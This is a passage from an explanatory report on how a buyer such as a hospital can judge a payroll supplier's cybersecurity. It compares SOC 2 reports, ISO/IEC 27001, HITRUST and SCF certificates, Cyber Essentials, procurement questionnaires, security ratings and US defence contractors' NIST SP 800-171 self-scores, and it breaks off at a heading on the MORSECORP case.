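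Some controls never operate during the period. For example, a company that had no security incidents never used its procedure for handling them, so the accountant can check only the procedure's design. Accountants used to add wording to their report when this affected most controls under a criterion. According to CBIZ, the AICPA's 2022 guide no longer requires them to modify the opinion in such cases. The reader has to find these controls in the list of tests.

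### Two ways to include a voluntary framework

An ordinary SOC 2 opinion does not cover the Cybersecurity Framework, even if the company attaches a crosswalk. If a company has promised customers that it follows the framework, EY advises it to consider whether that promise is a commitment it should disclose in the system description. Disclosure alone would not change the criteria the accountant uses. However, an examination can include a framework in either of two ways.

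For an expanded report that the industry calls SOC 2+, the company asks the accountant to add criteria from another framework to the usual SOC 2 criteria. *Why Add Additional SOC 2 Criteria* (2022), by the audit firm Schellman, explains that in a Type 2 examination the accountant tests the controls for the added criteria over the same period and gives an opinion on them in the same report. The company still has to produce evidence for both sets of criteria, but it deals with one accountant and can combine much of the testing. Schellman, which sells these examinations, gives NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue as one possible addition. *Understanding SOC 2+ Reports and Frameworks* (Nyman, 2024) includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as another.

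The AICPA introduced SOC for Cybersecurity in 2017. Any organisation, such as a hospital or a manufacturer, can commission this examination, whereas SOC 2 is for service providers. It normally covers the organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk, although management can limit it to one unit or system. Management describes the programme, including any incident in the previous twelve months that significantly impaired its security objectives. The accountant gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls achieved those objectives.

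The AICPA (2022) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that it had considered the Cybersecurity Framework, among other documents, when it wrote the criteria for this examination. The criteria do not prescribe a particular set of controls, and the AICPA acknowledges in the letter that no programme can guarantee to prevent breaches. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an organisation may also use other suitable criteria, so the framework's outcomes could in principle replace the AICPA's criteria.

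Either way, the accountant first needs criteria to measure against. The AICPA's own criteria automatically count as suitable under the profession's standards, but NIST's outcomes do not, so the accountant and management would have to define the vaguer outcomes more precisely. For "Incidents are contained", they might agree that the company must isolate an infected computer within an hour. The hospital would need to see that definition to judge how far it could rely on the opinion.

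| | SOC 2+ | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The system behind a supplier's service | Usually an organisation's whole cybersecurity risk programme |
| Criteria for controls | The SOC 2 criteria, plus those of another framework | The SOC 2 criteria for security, availability and confidentiality, or other suitable criteria |
| Intended readers | Customers, partners and others who understand the system | Anyone, including investors |
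| Detail on testing | A Type 2 report lists tests and results | The report gives an opinion without listing the tests |
| Subcontractors' controls | The company may exclude them | The description must cover them if they are part of the programme |
| Reported uptake | 7 of the 73 SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's study | No count in the AICPA's survey summaries |

The whole-organisation examination seems to fit the Cybersecurity Framework better, especially its Govern function, which covers strategy and oversight. But SOC 2+ is more useful to the hospital because it shows the individual tests on the system that will hold the hospital's data.

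Neither seems to be common. Seven of the SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's sample (9.6%) were SOC 2+ reports, and CBIZ does not say how many of those used NIST's framework. Some publishers also restrict the use of their standards in combined reports, though this is unlikely to be a problem for a free government document. Demand for ordinary SOC reports is clearly growing. The AICPA's *SOC survey results point to the value of SOC 1 and 2* (2023) linked an increase of almost 50% to awareness of IT security at third parties, and its *Discover the latest trends in SOC Reporting* (2024) described an expanding market.

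### How a clean report can mislead

The hospital can easily miss that a report's scope leaves out the system holding its data. For example, the payroll company might have bought a competitor last year and now run the hospital's account on the competitor's old software, while the report covers only the company's original product. Both products carry the same brand, so the hospital would have to compare the system's name in the report with the one in its contract.

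A less visible gap is that the examination may not cover subcontractors. The payroll company probably rents its servers from a cloud provider, which manages the building, the hardware and perhaps the backups. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the "carve-out" method, the company leaves them out and lists the controls it expects the subcontractor to have. About 90% of the reports in CBIZ's pooled sample involved subcontractors, and 96% of these used only the carve-out method. The other 4% used both. CBIZ considers carving subcontractors out sensible, since a provider the size of Amazon cannot take part in every customer's examination. But the hospital then needs the cloud provider's own report to learn whether the expected controls exist.

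Other controls are the customer's job. A company's SOC 2 report usually lists some that it assumes its customers carry out, and the reports in CBIZ's study listed about nine on average. The payroll company might require the hospital to report when a hospital payroll clerk leaves, so that the company can close the clerk's account. If nobody at the hospital knows that this is their responsibility, a former clerk could go on reading colleagues' salaries, even if the company always closes the accounts of its own employees who leave.

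The report also becomes outdated. In CBIZ's pooled sample, accountants took an average of 70 days after the end of the period to issue a report, and the slowest took 215. A report for the calendar year would typically arrive in March, and a customer might still be relying on it in November, more than ten months after the last day it covers. By then, the supplier could have moved to a new system or lost the employee who ran the leaver process. Suppliers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. Management writes the letter and no accountant tests it, so it provides no more assurance than any other self-assessment.

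### How to read a report

The accountant's opinion is the best place to start, because it identifies the system, the categories, the type of report, the period and any excluded subcontractors. If the company claims that the examination covered the Cybersecurity Framework, the opinion should name the framework as one of the sets of criteria. Companies can add their own material in a final section, but the consultancy Pivot Point Security explains that the accountant's report does not cover it. Management's explanations of exceptions also go in that section. If management writes "we have since fixed this", the hospital can treat the statement as a promise and ask for evidence.

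Next, the hospital should trace each outcome it cares about to a control and a test. For leavers, it would look for the deadline, the systems the control covers, the test method and the result. Comparing departure dates with account records for 25 leavers gives much stronger evidence than asking the security manager about the process. If a test found no exceptions, the report may not give the sample size, so the hospital may have to ask for it and for the source of the list of leavers.

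The hospital can also check whether the accountant wrote the report specifically for this company. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Linton suggests asking whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry and whether the tests suit the controls. If a payroll company's report leaves out the accuracy of payments or changes to bank details, that is a reason to call the company. The hospital can ask about the accounting firm's size, experience and latest peer review, in which other accountants check its work.

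Finally, someone at the hospital has to take charge of the controls that the company left to its customers, and someone has to obtain the reports of the important subcontractors.

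## Certification schemes

The payroll company may send the hospital a certificate, most often for ISO/IEC 27001, instead of an accountant's report. The certificate usually fits on a page and doesn't list the tests or their results, so the hospital has to know what the certifier requires of every company it certifies.

*Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) cites a worldwide count, published by ISO in 2020, of 36,362 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 68,930 sites. Technology companies held most of the certificates.

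### How a company obtains an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to decide how to protect its information and to check that it is doing so. The organisation must build and run the system before an auditor can certify it.

Certification starts with a scope statement. The payroll company might include its main product and head office but leave out the old software it acquired with a competitor. It has to consider its customers' requirements and its links with other organisations, but it decides the scope itself. The certificate gives the scope, often in a single sentence, and the hospital should compare it with its contract.

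The company then assesses its risks. It decides how it will rate them and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, names an owner for each risk, and estimates the likelihood and consequences. If a risk is above its threshold, the company can add controls, stop the risky activity, share the risk (for example, through insurance) or deliberately accept it.

The company then compares its chosen controls with the 93 reference controls in an annex to the standard and records the result in a statement of applicability. This document lists the controls the company considers necessary, gives the reasons for including them and records whether each is in place. The company must also justify leaving out any reference control. A company that writes no software, for instance, could exclude secure coding. The statement is the most useful document for a customer who wants to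 know which controls a certified company has chosen and put in place, but the company decides whether to share it.

The certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, review the scope and check whether the company has done its own internal audit and management review. They then decide whether the company is ready for stage 2, in which they interview staff, observe work and inspect samples of records to see whether the system operates as documented. For example, they might compare the dates when several employees left with the dates when their accounts were closed, then ask what the company did the last time it found that an account had been closed late.

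Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its purpose, as when nobody has ever carried out a risk assessment. A minor one is a more limited lapse, such as one account that stayed open too long. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification, which does not depend on reaching a percentage score.

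The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a year to examine part of the system, then carry out a full renewal audit before the certificate expires. If the company stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These visits provide some continuing supervision, but the auditors don't give an opinion on whether particular controls worked all year, as an accountant does in a Type 2 SOC 2 report.

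ISO writes the standard but does not certify organizations against it. Commercial certification bodies do, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, accredits them. The accreditation body reviews the certifiers' files and accompanies some of their auditors on visits. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a hospital in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another. A certifier can legally operate without accreditation, and its certificates may look much like accredited ones. The hospital should therefore look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm the certificate in a public register or with the certifier.

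### Why a company can pass with a risk it has accepted

ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers a company's management system, so auditors mainly check whether the company makes and carries out its security decisions properly. They don't require every company to reach the same level of security.

Suppose the payroll company keeps all its backups online. In its risk assessment, the company rates a ransomware attack as unlikely and concludes that an offline copy would cost too much. The manager who owns the risk signs a document accepting it. The company can still be certified if the decision follows its own method and falls within its own risk threshold, because the standard has no fixed rule that one copy must be offline. The auditors could challenge an implausible rating, and they would expect the company to test its backups in line with its policy.

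If the payroll company rates consequences by its own losses, it may give little weight to several thousand nurses and porters going unpaid for a month. The hospital might have made a different decision. The company also sets its own deadline for closing the accounts of staff who leave, because the reference control on access rights refers to the company's own rules. NIST's framework also lets the company set this deadline.

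This flexibility is intentional and resembles how NIST lets organisations choose their own targets. It makes the certificate fairly good evidence that the company has a working method for managing risk, but weak evidence that it achieves any particular outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. Other schemes leave the company less discretion.

### How HITRUST scores a control

HITRUST, a US organisation that began in health care, maintains its own catalogue of security requirements, the HITRUST CSF. The initials come from "Common Security Framework", so a supplier that says it is "CSF certified" may not be referring to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. FAIR Health (2025), a US non-profit that manages health insurance claims data, announced that a single HITRUST report had confirmed that its systems for electronic health information met both HITRUST's criteria and "the objectives specified in the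 NIST Cybersecurity Framework".

Only HITRUST's most demanding assessment, the r2, can lead to this double result. The company fills in a questionnaire about matters such as how many records it holds and whether its systems are accessible from the internet, and HITRUST's software generates a set of requirements from the answers. An outside assessor then validates the company's scores for each requirement on up to five levels of maturity. The accounting firm Wipfli gives the weights in *HITRUST scoring 101*:

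- **Policy (15%)**: whether a rule requires the control.
- **Procedure (20%)**: whether instructions explain how to carry it out.
- **Implemented (40%)**: whether people and systems actually do it.
- **Measured (10%)**: whether the company monitors how well it works.
- **Managed (15%)**: whether the company acts on what it finds.

HITRUST illustrates its scoring with an example in which a company must document, test and approve every change to its information systems. For a payroll company, an untested change could mean thousands of wrong payments. The assessment in the example covers an application, an operating system, a database and a network.

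**Policy.** The company has written policies for all four. The network policy doesn't mention testing, so it covers two of the three elements (67%), while the others cover all three. The average is about 92%. HITRUST gives full marks for 90% or more, so the policy rating is 100%.

**Procedure.** Three parts of the technology have complete written instructions, and each earns 100%. The network staff all understand and follow an unwritten procedure, which earns only 25%. The average is 81.25%, and HITRUST awards 75% for averages from 66% to 89%.

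To score **Implemented**, the assessor examines ten changes from the process that covers the application, operating system and database. The company documented five of them, tested three and approved three. Of ten network changes, it documented two, tested one and approved one. The average across the four parts and three elements is 31%, which falls in the 11% to 32% band and earns 25%.

If the company has chosen not to include the two optional levels, Measured and Managed, the calculation is:

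| Level | Rating | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| Procedure | 75% | 20 | 15 |
| Implemented | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| Total | | 75 available | 40 |

Three-quarters of the company's points come from having rules and instructions that its staff mostly didn't follow. Because averages are scored in bands, an implementation average of 33% instead of 31% would have doubled the points for that level from 10 to 20, while an average of 90% earns as much as 100%.

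A score of 40 is poor, but the company can still pass because the pass marks apply to averages. To earn the r2 certificate, it must average at least 62 in each of HITRUST's subject areas, called domains. For the NIST certificate, it must also average at least 70 in every function and category of the Cybersecurity Framework, based on the requirements that HITRUST has mapped to each.

Because scores are averaged, a category can pass even if some of its requirements are documented but not implemented. If the company leaves out the two optional levels, a requirement with perfect documents scores 75 if it is fully implemented and 35 if it is not implemented at all. If a share *f* of the perfectly documented requirements in a category are not implemented and the rest are fully implemented, the average is 75 − 40*f*. This stays at or above 70 as long as *f* is no more than 12.5%, or one requirement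 in eight. For the r2 threshold of 62, the limit is 32.5%, or almost a third of the requirements in a domain.

These are extreme cases, and HITRUST has safeguards against them. Its staff review the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. Schellman's *Understanding the HITRUST Scoring Rubric* (2022) explains that a requirement scoring below about 71 needs a written correction plan, even if the average for its domain is high enough for certification. The NIST report also lists mapped requirements that scored below full marks for policy, procedure or implementation, so a customer who receives the whole report can find the weak ones.

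### What a HITRUST result shows about NIST's framework

HITRUST's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework v2.0 Certification Report* (2025) is a sample certificate for a fictional company. It gives an average score for every function, category and subcategory, but the pass mark applies only to functions and categories. A company could therefore score badly on PR.DS-11, the subcategory on backups, and still pass if it did well enough on the rest of the Data Security category. A hospital reading such a report should check the backup score and the requirements behind it, as well as whether the company is certified.

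HITRUST is unusually frank about the sample's limits, stating that the assessor's procedures "were not designed to detect all instances" of failure to follow NIST's framework. The scope includes a customer portal, two offices and a data centre, but excludes an optional card payment page. HITRUST covers the whole Core but not Profiles or Tiers, so the certificate doesn't show whether the company chose sensible targets for its own risks or how rigorously it manages them overall.

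A HITRUST r2 assessment must include the relevant controls of subcontractors such as cloud providers, whereas most SOC 2 reports exclude them. The HITRUST assessor can rely on the subcontractor's own certificate or on another recent report.

The testing rules in HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* (2026) are also more specific than the AICPA's criteria. Assessors cannot rely on interviews alone or draw a sample from a source that lists only successes. For example, to check whether every computer has antivirus software, they cannot choose computers from the antivirus program's own list. A new control must have operated for at least 90 days before an assessor can count it, but a new policy needs only 60 days. Since the assessor's work can last 90 days, a company can write a missing policy in the first 30 and still get credit for it.

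The minimum samples are fairly small. For controls that operate as needed, HITRUST (2023) requires assessors to test 10% of cases when there are between 50 and 249. If 60 people left the payroll company during the period, an assessor could check only six. If the control had failed for 18 of the 60, a random sample of six would still have about a 10% chance of finding no failures.

### The "NIST CSF 2.0" certificate from the Secure Controls Framework

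The Secure Controls Framework Council, a private US company, maintains a catalogue of more than 1,200 controls. For its "SCF Certified - NIST CSF 2.0" certificate, an assessor tests the controls that the Council has mapped to NIST's framework. NIST is not involved in the certification.

The SCF Council's *Secure Controls Framework Conformity Assessment Program (SCF CAP) Body of Knowledge* (2026) sets out the program's rules. The company first assesses itself and declares the result, then hires an assessment organisation accredited by The Cyber AB. The Cyber AB is separate from the Council and is also the accreditation body for the US Defense Department's supplier certification. Only accredited organisations may issue the certificate, and the Council treats anyone else's use of the name as trademark infringement.

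The assessor marks each control as satisfactory, deficient, not applicable or covered by an acceptable alternative. The overall result then falls into one of four grades:

| Grade | Controls with adequate evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly Conforms | 100% | Pass |
| Conforms | At least 80%, with no material control deficient | Pass |
| Significant Deficiency | 70% to just under 80%, with no material control deficient | Fail |
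| Material Weakness | Under 70%, or any material control deficient | Fail |

A material control is one so basic that nothing else can make up for its absence, whereas HITRUST's averages let a company partly offset a fundamental failure with many small successes. If all 250 controls in the Council's mapping apply, a company could still be deficient in 50 non-material ones and receive the certificate. The hospital should ask whether the company "conforms" or "strictly conforms", and which controls failed.

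It may have trouble getting an answer to the second question. The assessor writes a detailed technical report, which the Council intends for internal use, and a short executive report for customers.

The depth of testing also varies. At the "standard" level, the assessor confirms that controls exist and have no obvious errors. Higher levels provide more confidence that the controls operate as intended, and the most thorough level adds evidence that they do so consistently. The Council recommends the standard level for manual, point-in-time assessments. A certificate based on such an assessment is closer to a Type 1 SOC 2 report than to a Type 2, although the Council requires technical safeguards to have run for at least 60 days.

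The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the company assesses itself and declares that it still conforms, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier has to send auditors back. If the employee who closes departing employees' accounts resigns six months after the assessment, it might be another two and a half years before an outsider notices that accounts have been left open.

The Council's mapping uses only the functional rationale, which compares results instead of wording. This is a strength, but the Council, not NIST, still decides which controls are enough for an outcome as vague as "Incidents are contained".

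### Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which dates from 2014, covers much less. It focuses on protecting organisations from common internet attacks. Cyphere, a UK security company, lists the scheme's five technical controls as firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. A company has to meet all five on everything in scope.

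Some of the requirements are far more specific than anything in NIST's Core. For example, companies must install fixes for serious software flaws within 14 days of release. Two assessors who look at the same laptop should usually agree on whether it passes. A company also can't justify an unpatched laptop by saying it considered the risk and accepted it, as it might under ISO/IEC 27001.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK government, owns the Cyber Essentials scheme. The company IASME runs it and licenses the certification bodies. Experts from both organisations review the requirements every year, according to IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025). The latest version, which took effect in April 2026, keeps the same five controls but changes the marking and certification process, according to IASME's *Important Update* (2026).

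Cyber Essentials has two levels. For the basic certificate, the company answers a questionnaire and an assessor marks the answers without testing the systems. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the company's devices and checks that the controls work. Both certificates last a year. The difference matters a lot to the hospital, because a company that wrongly believes it has updated every laptop can still pass the basic level.

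Even the higher level covers only part of NIST's framework. Logiq, a UK security consultancy, notes that certification doesn't assess every aspect of governance, resilience or defence against targeted attacks. Backups aren't among the five controls, so a company could pass without being able to restore lost payroll records. User access control, which is one of the five, includes removing the accounts of people who leave, and this is directly relevant to an outcome in NIST's Core.

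### Comparing the certificates

The table compares what the hospital could learn from each one.

| | What the assessor tests | Who sets the pass mark | Who approves the assessor | What a pass shows about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The management system and a sample of the controls that the company chose | ISO sets the requirements; the company sets its own risk threshold | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | The company has a method for managing risk, which supports many Govern and Identify outcomes; specific outcomes depend on the controls it chose |
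| HITRUST r2 with NIST report | Documents and implementation for a tailored set of requirements | HITRUST | HITRUST | Average scores reached HITRUST's threshold in every category, within the scope |
| SCF Certified - NIST CSF 2.0 | The Council's controls that it maps to the framework | The Council | The Cyber AB | At least 80% of those controls had adequate evidence, and no material control was deficient |
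| Cyber Essentials Plus | Five technical controls | The NCSC, with IASME | IASME, through its certification bodies | Some outcomes under Protect were in place at the time of the test; little about the other functions |

The two certificates that mention NIST's framework cover more of it than the others do, but the assessors establish less than the certificates' names imply. HITRUST writes the requirements, approves the assessors, reviews their work and issues the certificate. Having one organisation do all of this can make results more consistent, but it means that no separate accreditation body checks how HITRUST applies its own rules. The Secure Controls Framework programme has an outside accreditation body but fewer checks after the certificate is issued.

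Cyber Essentials Plus supports the narrowest conclusion but is the easiest to interpret. If the hospital mainly worries about a criminal exploiting an old flaw in the payroll company's laptops, a recent Plus certificate may be more informative than a broader certificate that depends on averages.

### The case for private certificates

NIST leaves others to interpret outcomes such as "Incidents are contained", and private certificates provide a common interpretation. If 200 hospitals use the same payroll company and each interprets that phrase differently, the company faces 200 different demands. With a common set of requirements, all the hospitals can use the result of a single assessment. HITRUST argued this in comments to NIST in 2016, saying that without clear shared expectations, health care organisations would face higher costs and more risk.

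Certificates also help organisations that lack the expertise to design their own controls. The *Health Care and Public Health Sector Cybersecurity Framework Implementation Guide* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, explains that NIST's generic approach works well for organisations that specify their own controls but is less efficient for those that start from an outside catalogue. The guide adapts the approach for the latter. A small clinic with one IT employee could reasonably prefer a ready-made list to a blank Target Profile.

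A fixed pass mark can expose weaknesses that a company would otherwise explain away, because a certifier can refuse to pass it. A company that sets its own target can leave out whatever it finds difficult. Some firms that promote certificates also profit from demand for them. ComplianceForge, for example, sells policy sets for NIST's framework for $1,980 and procedures for $4,700.

HITRUST argues that its certificates are associated with fewer breaches. It reports that 99.62% of certified environments had no reported breach in 2025 (HITRUST, 2026), but organisations that seek certification may already be more careful than others.

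### The objection that certificates make the framework rigid

Certifiers need to apply the same requirements to many companies, so they have to decide in advance some questions that NIST leaves to each organisation. Companies may then focus on meeting these requirements and pay less attention to their own risks.

HITRUST awards only a quarter of the procedure points for a procedure that is not written down, even if every network administrator follows it reliably. A company with such a procedure may still achieve the outcome that NIST describes. Written procedures are useful, especially when an administrator resigns, but a small company might reduce its risk more by spending the time testing its backups.

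Both private schemes can adapt to the company. HITRUST selects requirements according to a company's size, technology and other risk factors, and the Secure Controls Framework Council also offers a certificate for a set of controls that the company chooses. Some HITRUST requirements let a company accept a risk. In another of HITRUST's examples, a company has encrypted 75 of its 100 mobile devices but scores zero on a requirement to document why encrypting the rest isn't reasonable and that it accepts the risk. It could have met the requirement by writing this down, without encrypting any of the other 25 devices.

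Such adjustments make an assessment fit the company better, but they also make certificates harder to compare. Two suppliers can hold the same HITRUST certificate after meeting different sets of requirements. A certifier can't fully resolve this conflict, because buyers need uniform tests to compare suppliers, while NIST's framework depends on organisations making different choices.

The objection is strongest when a buyer accepts the certificate as proof that a supplier follows the framework, or rejects every supplier without one, and much weaker when the buyer uses the certificate as a minimum. The hospital could accept a HITRUST or Cyber Essentials Plus certificate as evidence of basic safeguards, then ask the payroll company for its Target Profile and evidence on the outcomes that matter most to payroll, such as restoring backups and preventing unauthorised changes to bank details.

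## Procurement questionnaires and self-reported scores

A hospital can use a questionnaire to ask its payroll company about outcomes that an audit report or certificate leaves out, such as when the company last restored its database from a backup. Questionnaires cost little, and a small supplier that can't afford an audit can still answer one. But unless the hospital asks for proof, it gets only the supplier's self-assessment.

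### From risk tier to contract

A hospital may have hundreds of suppliers, so its staff usually sort them first by inherent risk, which is the harm a supplier could cause if its safeguards failed. They consider what data the supplier will hold, whether it will connect to the hospital's network and how long the hospital could manage without it. A florist goes in the lowest tier and may get no questions. A payroll company goes in the highest tier because it will hold thousands of people's bank details and has to pay them every month.

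The tier guides the choice of form. A buyer can write its own or use a standard one.

| Form | Publisher | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) | Shared Assessments, a US membership organisation | Questions on security, privacy and other supplier risks, in a long "Core" version and a short "Lite" one |
| Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) | The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit | Yes-or-no questions about cloud services (261 in version 4), each linked to a control in the Alliance's own catalogue |
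| Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) | EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, with partner groups | Questions for companies that sell software and services to colleges |
| Custom form | The buyer | Whatever the buyer wants to know |

A standard form saves the supplier from answering the same question in 200 different wordings. A cloud company can also publish its completed CAIQ in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, where any customer can read it. But a standard form is unlikely to cover how a payroll company checks a request to change a nurse's bank details, so a hospital might send the SIG with ten questions of its own.

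A reviewer checks the answers for gaps and contradictions and asks for evidence on the most important points. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the hospital can ask the supplier to fix the problem by a set date, accept the risk or choose another supplier.

Finally, the hospital can make the answers part of the contract, so that a false answer is a breach. It can also require prompt notice of security incidents, reserve the right to inspect records, and oblige the supplier to correct any answer that stops being true. Without that last term, the supplier might have no duty to tell the hospital that an answer has become wrong.

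### Why answers drift towards "yes"

A procurement questionnaire might include the question "Do you remove leavers' access promptly?" The payroll company's security manager knows that the IT department closes most accounts within a day, that it sometimes forgets contractors, and that nobody has checked the old software the company got when it acquired a competitor. The form allows only "yes" or "no", and neither is quite right, but "yes" is closer to how the manager thinks of the process, and "promptly" is vague enough to permit it.

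Questionnaire answers can be wrong even when nobody lies. Vendors have a reason to answer "yes", which usually ends the matter, while a "no" leads to more questions, a promise to fix the problem and perhaps a lost contract. The person filling in the form may work in sales or may be copying from a library of past answers, which can preserve a mistake for years.

A "yes" can be weak evidence. Suppose 70% of suppliers close leavers' accounts on time, and all of them answer "yes". If 80% of the remaining suppliers also answer "yes", then 94 of every 100 suppliers give that answer, and it is true for 70 of them. A "yes" therefore raises the hospital's confidence in a supplier only from 70% to about 74%. A "no" is much more informative, because in this example only suppliers that don't close accounts on time give it.

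Buyers seem to know that questionnaire answers can be unreliable. In 2020, the ratings company RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, surveyed people who manage supplier risk. Most of them used questionnaires, but only 14% were highly confident that suppliers were doing what their answers claimed. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, so it had an interest in this result, though it is hard to find anyone in the industry who disputes it.

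Suppliers are less likely to give a wrong answer by accident when someone has to check the records to answer, as with the question "How many people left last quarter, and when did you close each account?" A supplier could still deliberately invent the figures.

### Security ratings as a partial check

The hospital can compare some of the supplier's answers with a security rating. Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard produce these ratings without the supplier's cooperation. They identify a supplier's internet addresses and look for problems visible from outside, such as outdated software, expired encryption certificates or traffic from infected computers. They combine the findings into a score.

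Security ratings can expose a false "yes" on a questionnaire. If the payroll company claims to install security updates within two weeks, but its customer portal runs software with a flaw that the manufacturer fixed a year ago, the hospital can ask why the portal wasn't updated. Ratings companies also update their scores often, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for next year's questionnaire.

But a scan from the internet can't show most of what the hospital wants to know, such as whether a former clerk's account is still open, whether the payroll company has tested its backups or whether two people approve each change to bank details. A scan can also attribute addresses to the wrong company. If the ratings company doesn't realise that the payroll company bought a competitor, it may leave out the old system that holds the hospital's data.

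Ratings companies don't always agree. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, 2021) compared several outside-in rating services, including their results for a single organisation, and found that the scores were broadly similar but did not fully agree. One organisation is too few to estimate how far ratings usually differ, but the result is a reason not to reject a supplier for falling a few points short on one company's scale. The individual findings behind a rating are more useful, because a buyer can ask the supplier to explain them.

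### How US defence contractors score themselves

Checking the accuracy of self-reported answers requires asking a supplier and an independent assessor the same questions. The US Defense Department (now using the name Department of War) has done this with some of its contractors. Since 2016, it has required contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data on weapons, to follow NIST's SP 800-171. Unlike the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 sets security requirements, 110 in all, and following it is a condition of the contract.

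The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) describes three levels of assessment, which roughly match a buyer's options of accepting an answer, reading the supporting documents or asking for proof.

| Level | Who assesses | What they do | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Rates itself, based on its own system security plan | Low |
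| Medium | Department staff | Read the plan's account of how the contractor meets each requirement | Medium |
| High | Department staff | Also examine evidence and watch demonstrations, such as a working login system | High |

All three use the same scoring. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet:

score = 110 − 5*a* − 3*b* − *c*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of unmet requirements at each weight. The department assigns five points to a requirement, such as limiting access to authorised users, if failing to meet it could lead to serious exploitation of the network or the theft of sensitive data. It assigns three points if the failure would have a specific and confined effect, and one point if the effect would be limited or indirect.

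| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Most points a contractor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is in place | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| No score possible | 1 | – |
| Total | 110 | 313 |

The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313, or −203. Only the system security plan requirement has no points value, because an assessor cannot score anything without the plan.

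One of the two requirements with a variable deduction is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Suppose a machine shop uses it for remote users and administrators but not for everyone else (−3), never scans its network for known flaws (−5) and has not tested its plan for handling incidents (−1). Its score of 101 looks excellent, but a reader who sees only the total would not know that the shop doesn't look for flaws an attacker could use.

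This method gives contractors less room to overrate themselves than most questionnaires do. With narrow exceptions, partly finished controls and plans to finish them earn no credit. If contractors still overrate themselves, vague wording can't be the whole explanation.

### What government assessors found

Contractors overrated themselves, apparently by a lot. The Net Effect (2022), a consultant's newsletter, reported that their self-scores averaged 56, while the average after Medium assessments was −58. The drop of 114 points is more than a third of the scale. One contractor lowered its own score from 110, which means meeting every requirement, to −203, which means meeting none of those that carry points. It's hard to see how a real assessment could produce an error that large, so the contractor may have entered the first score with little or no assessment.

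The 114-point gap partly reflects how well contractors describe their security. In a Medium assessment, department staff read the security plan but do not test the controls, so a contractor with good controls will score poorly if its plan describes them badly. A contractor can also score well by describing controls that nobody operates. The average depends, too, on which contractors the department chose to assess.

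John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which carries out many of the assessments, said that only 25% of the companies it had assessed over several years were compliant, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. Compliance means meeting all 110 requirements, however, so a company can fail with a score of 109.

The most common failures among contractors included both serious and technical ones. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a presentation by two of the department's assessors (Henderson and Spence, 2022), ranks encryption first. The requirement calls for encryption software that has passed a specific government validation, so a company can encrypt its data well and still lose three points. Multifactor authentication came second, and failures there are harder to excuse. The top ten also included scanning for vulnerabilities,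 reviewing records of network activity and testing the response to an incident.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits covering 29 contractors. In all five, the department's contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements the auditors examined. Four of the audits found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords. The auditors also helped with five fraud investigations, and in three of those the contractor had left inactive accounts open. The 29 contractors were not a random sample, so the audits can't give a failure rate for the industry, but they show that for years a contractor could claim to meet the requirements with little risk that the department would check.

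In a yearly survey of defence contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services, the average self-score rose from −25 in 2022 to 51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

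Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, got different results when it surveyed 273 contractors in July 2026. *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* reports that 96% were confident their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score and a platform with FedRAMP authorisation, which the government gives to cloud services. Kiteworks treats both as necessary to support a score. It has a commercial interest in this test because it sells such platforms. The test also doesn't cover most of the 110 requirements, and neither survey checked the contractors' controls.

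### The MORSECORP case

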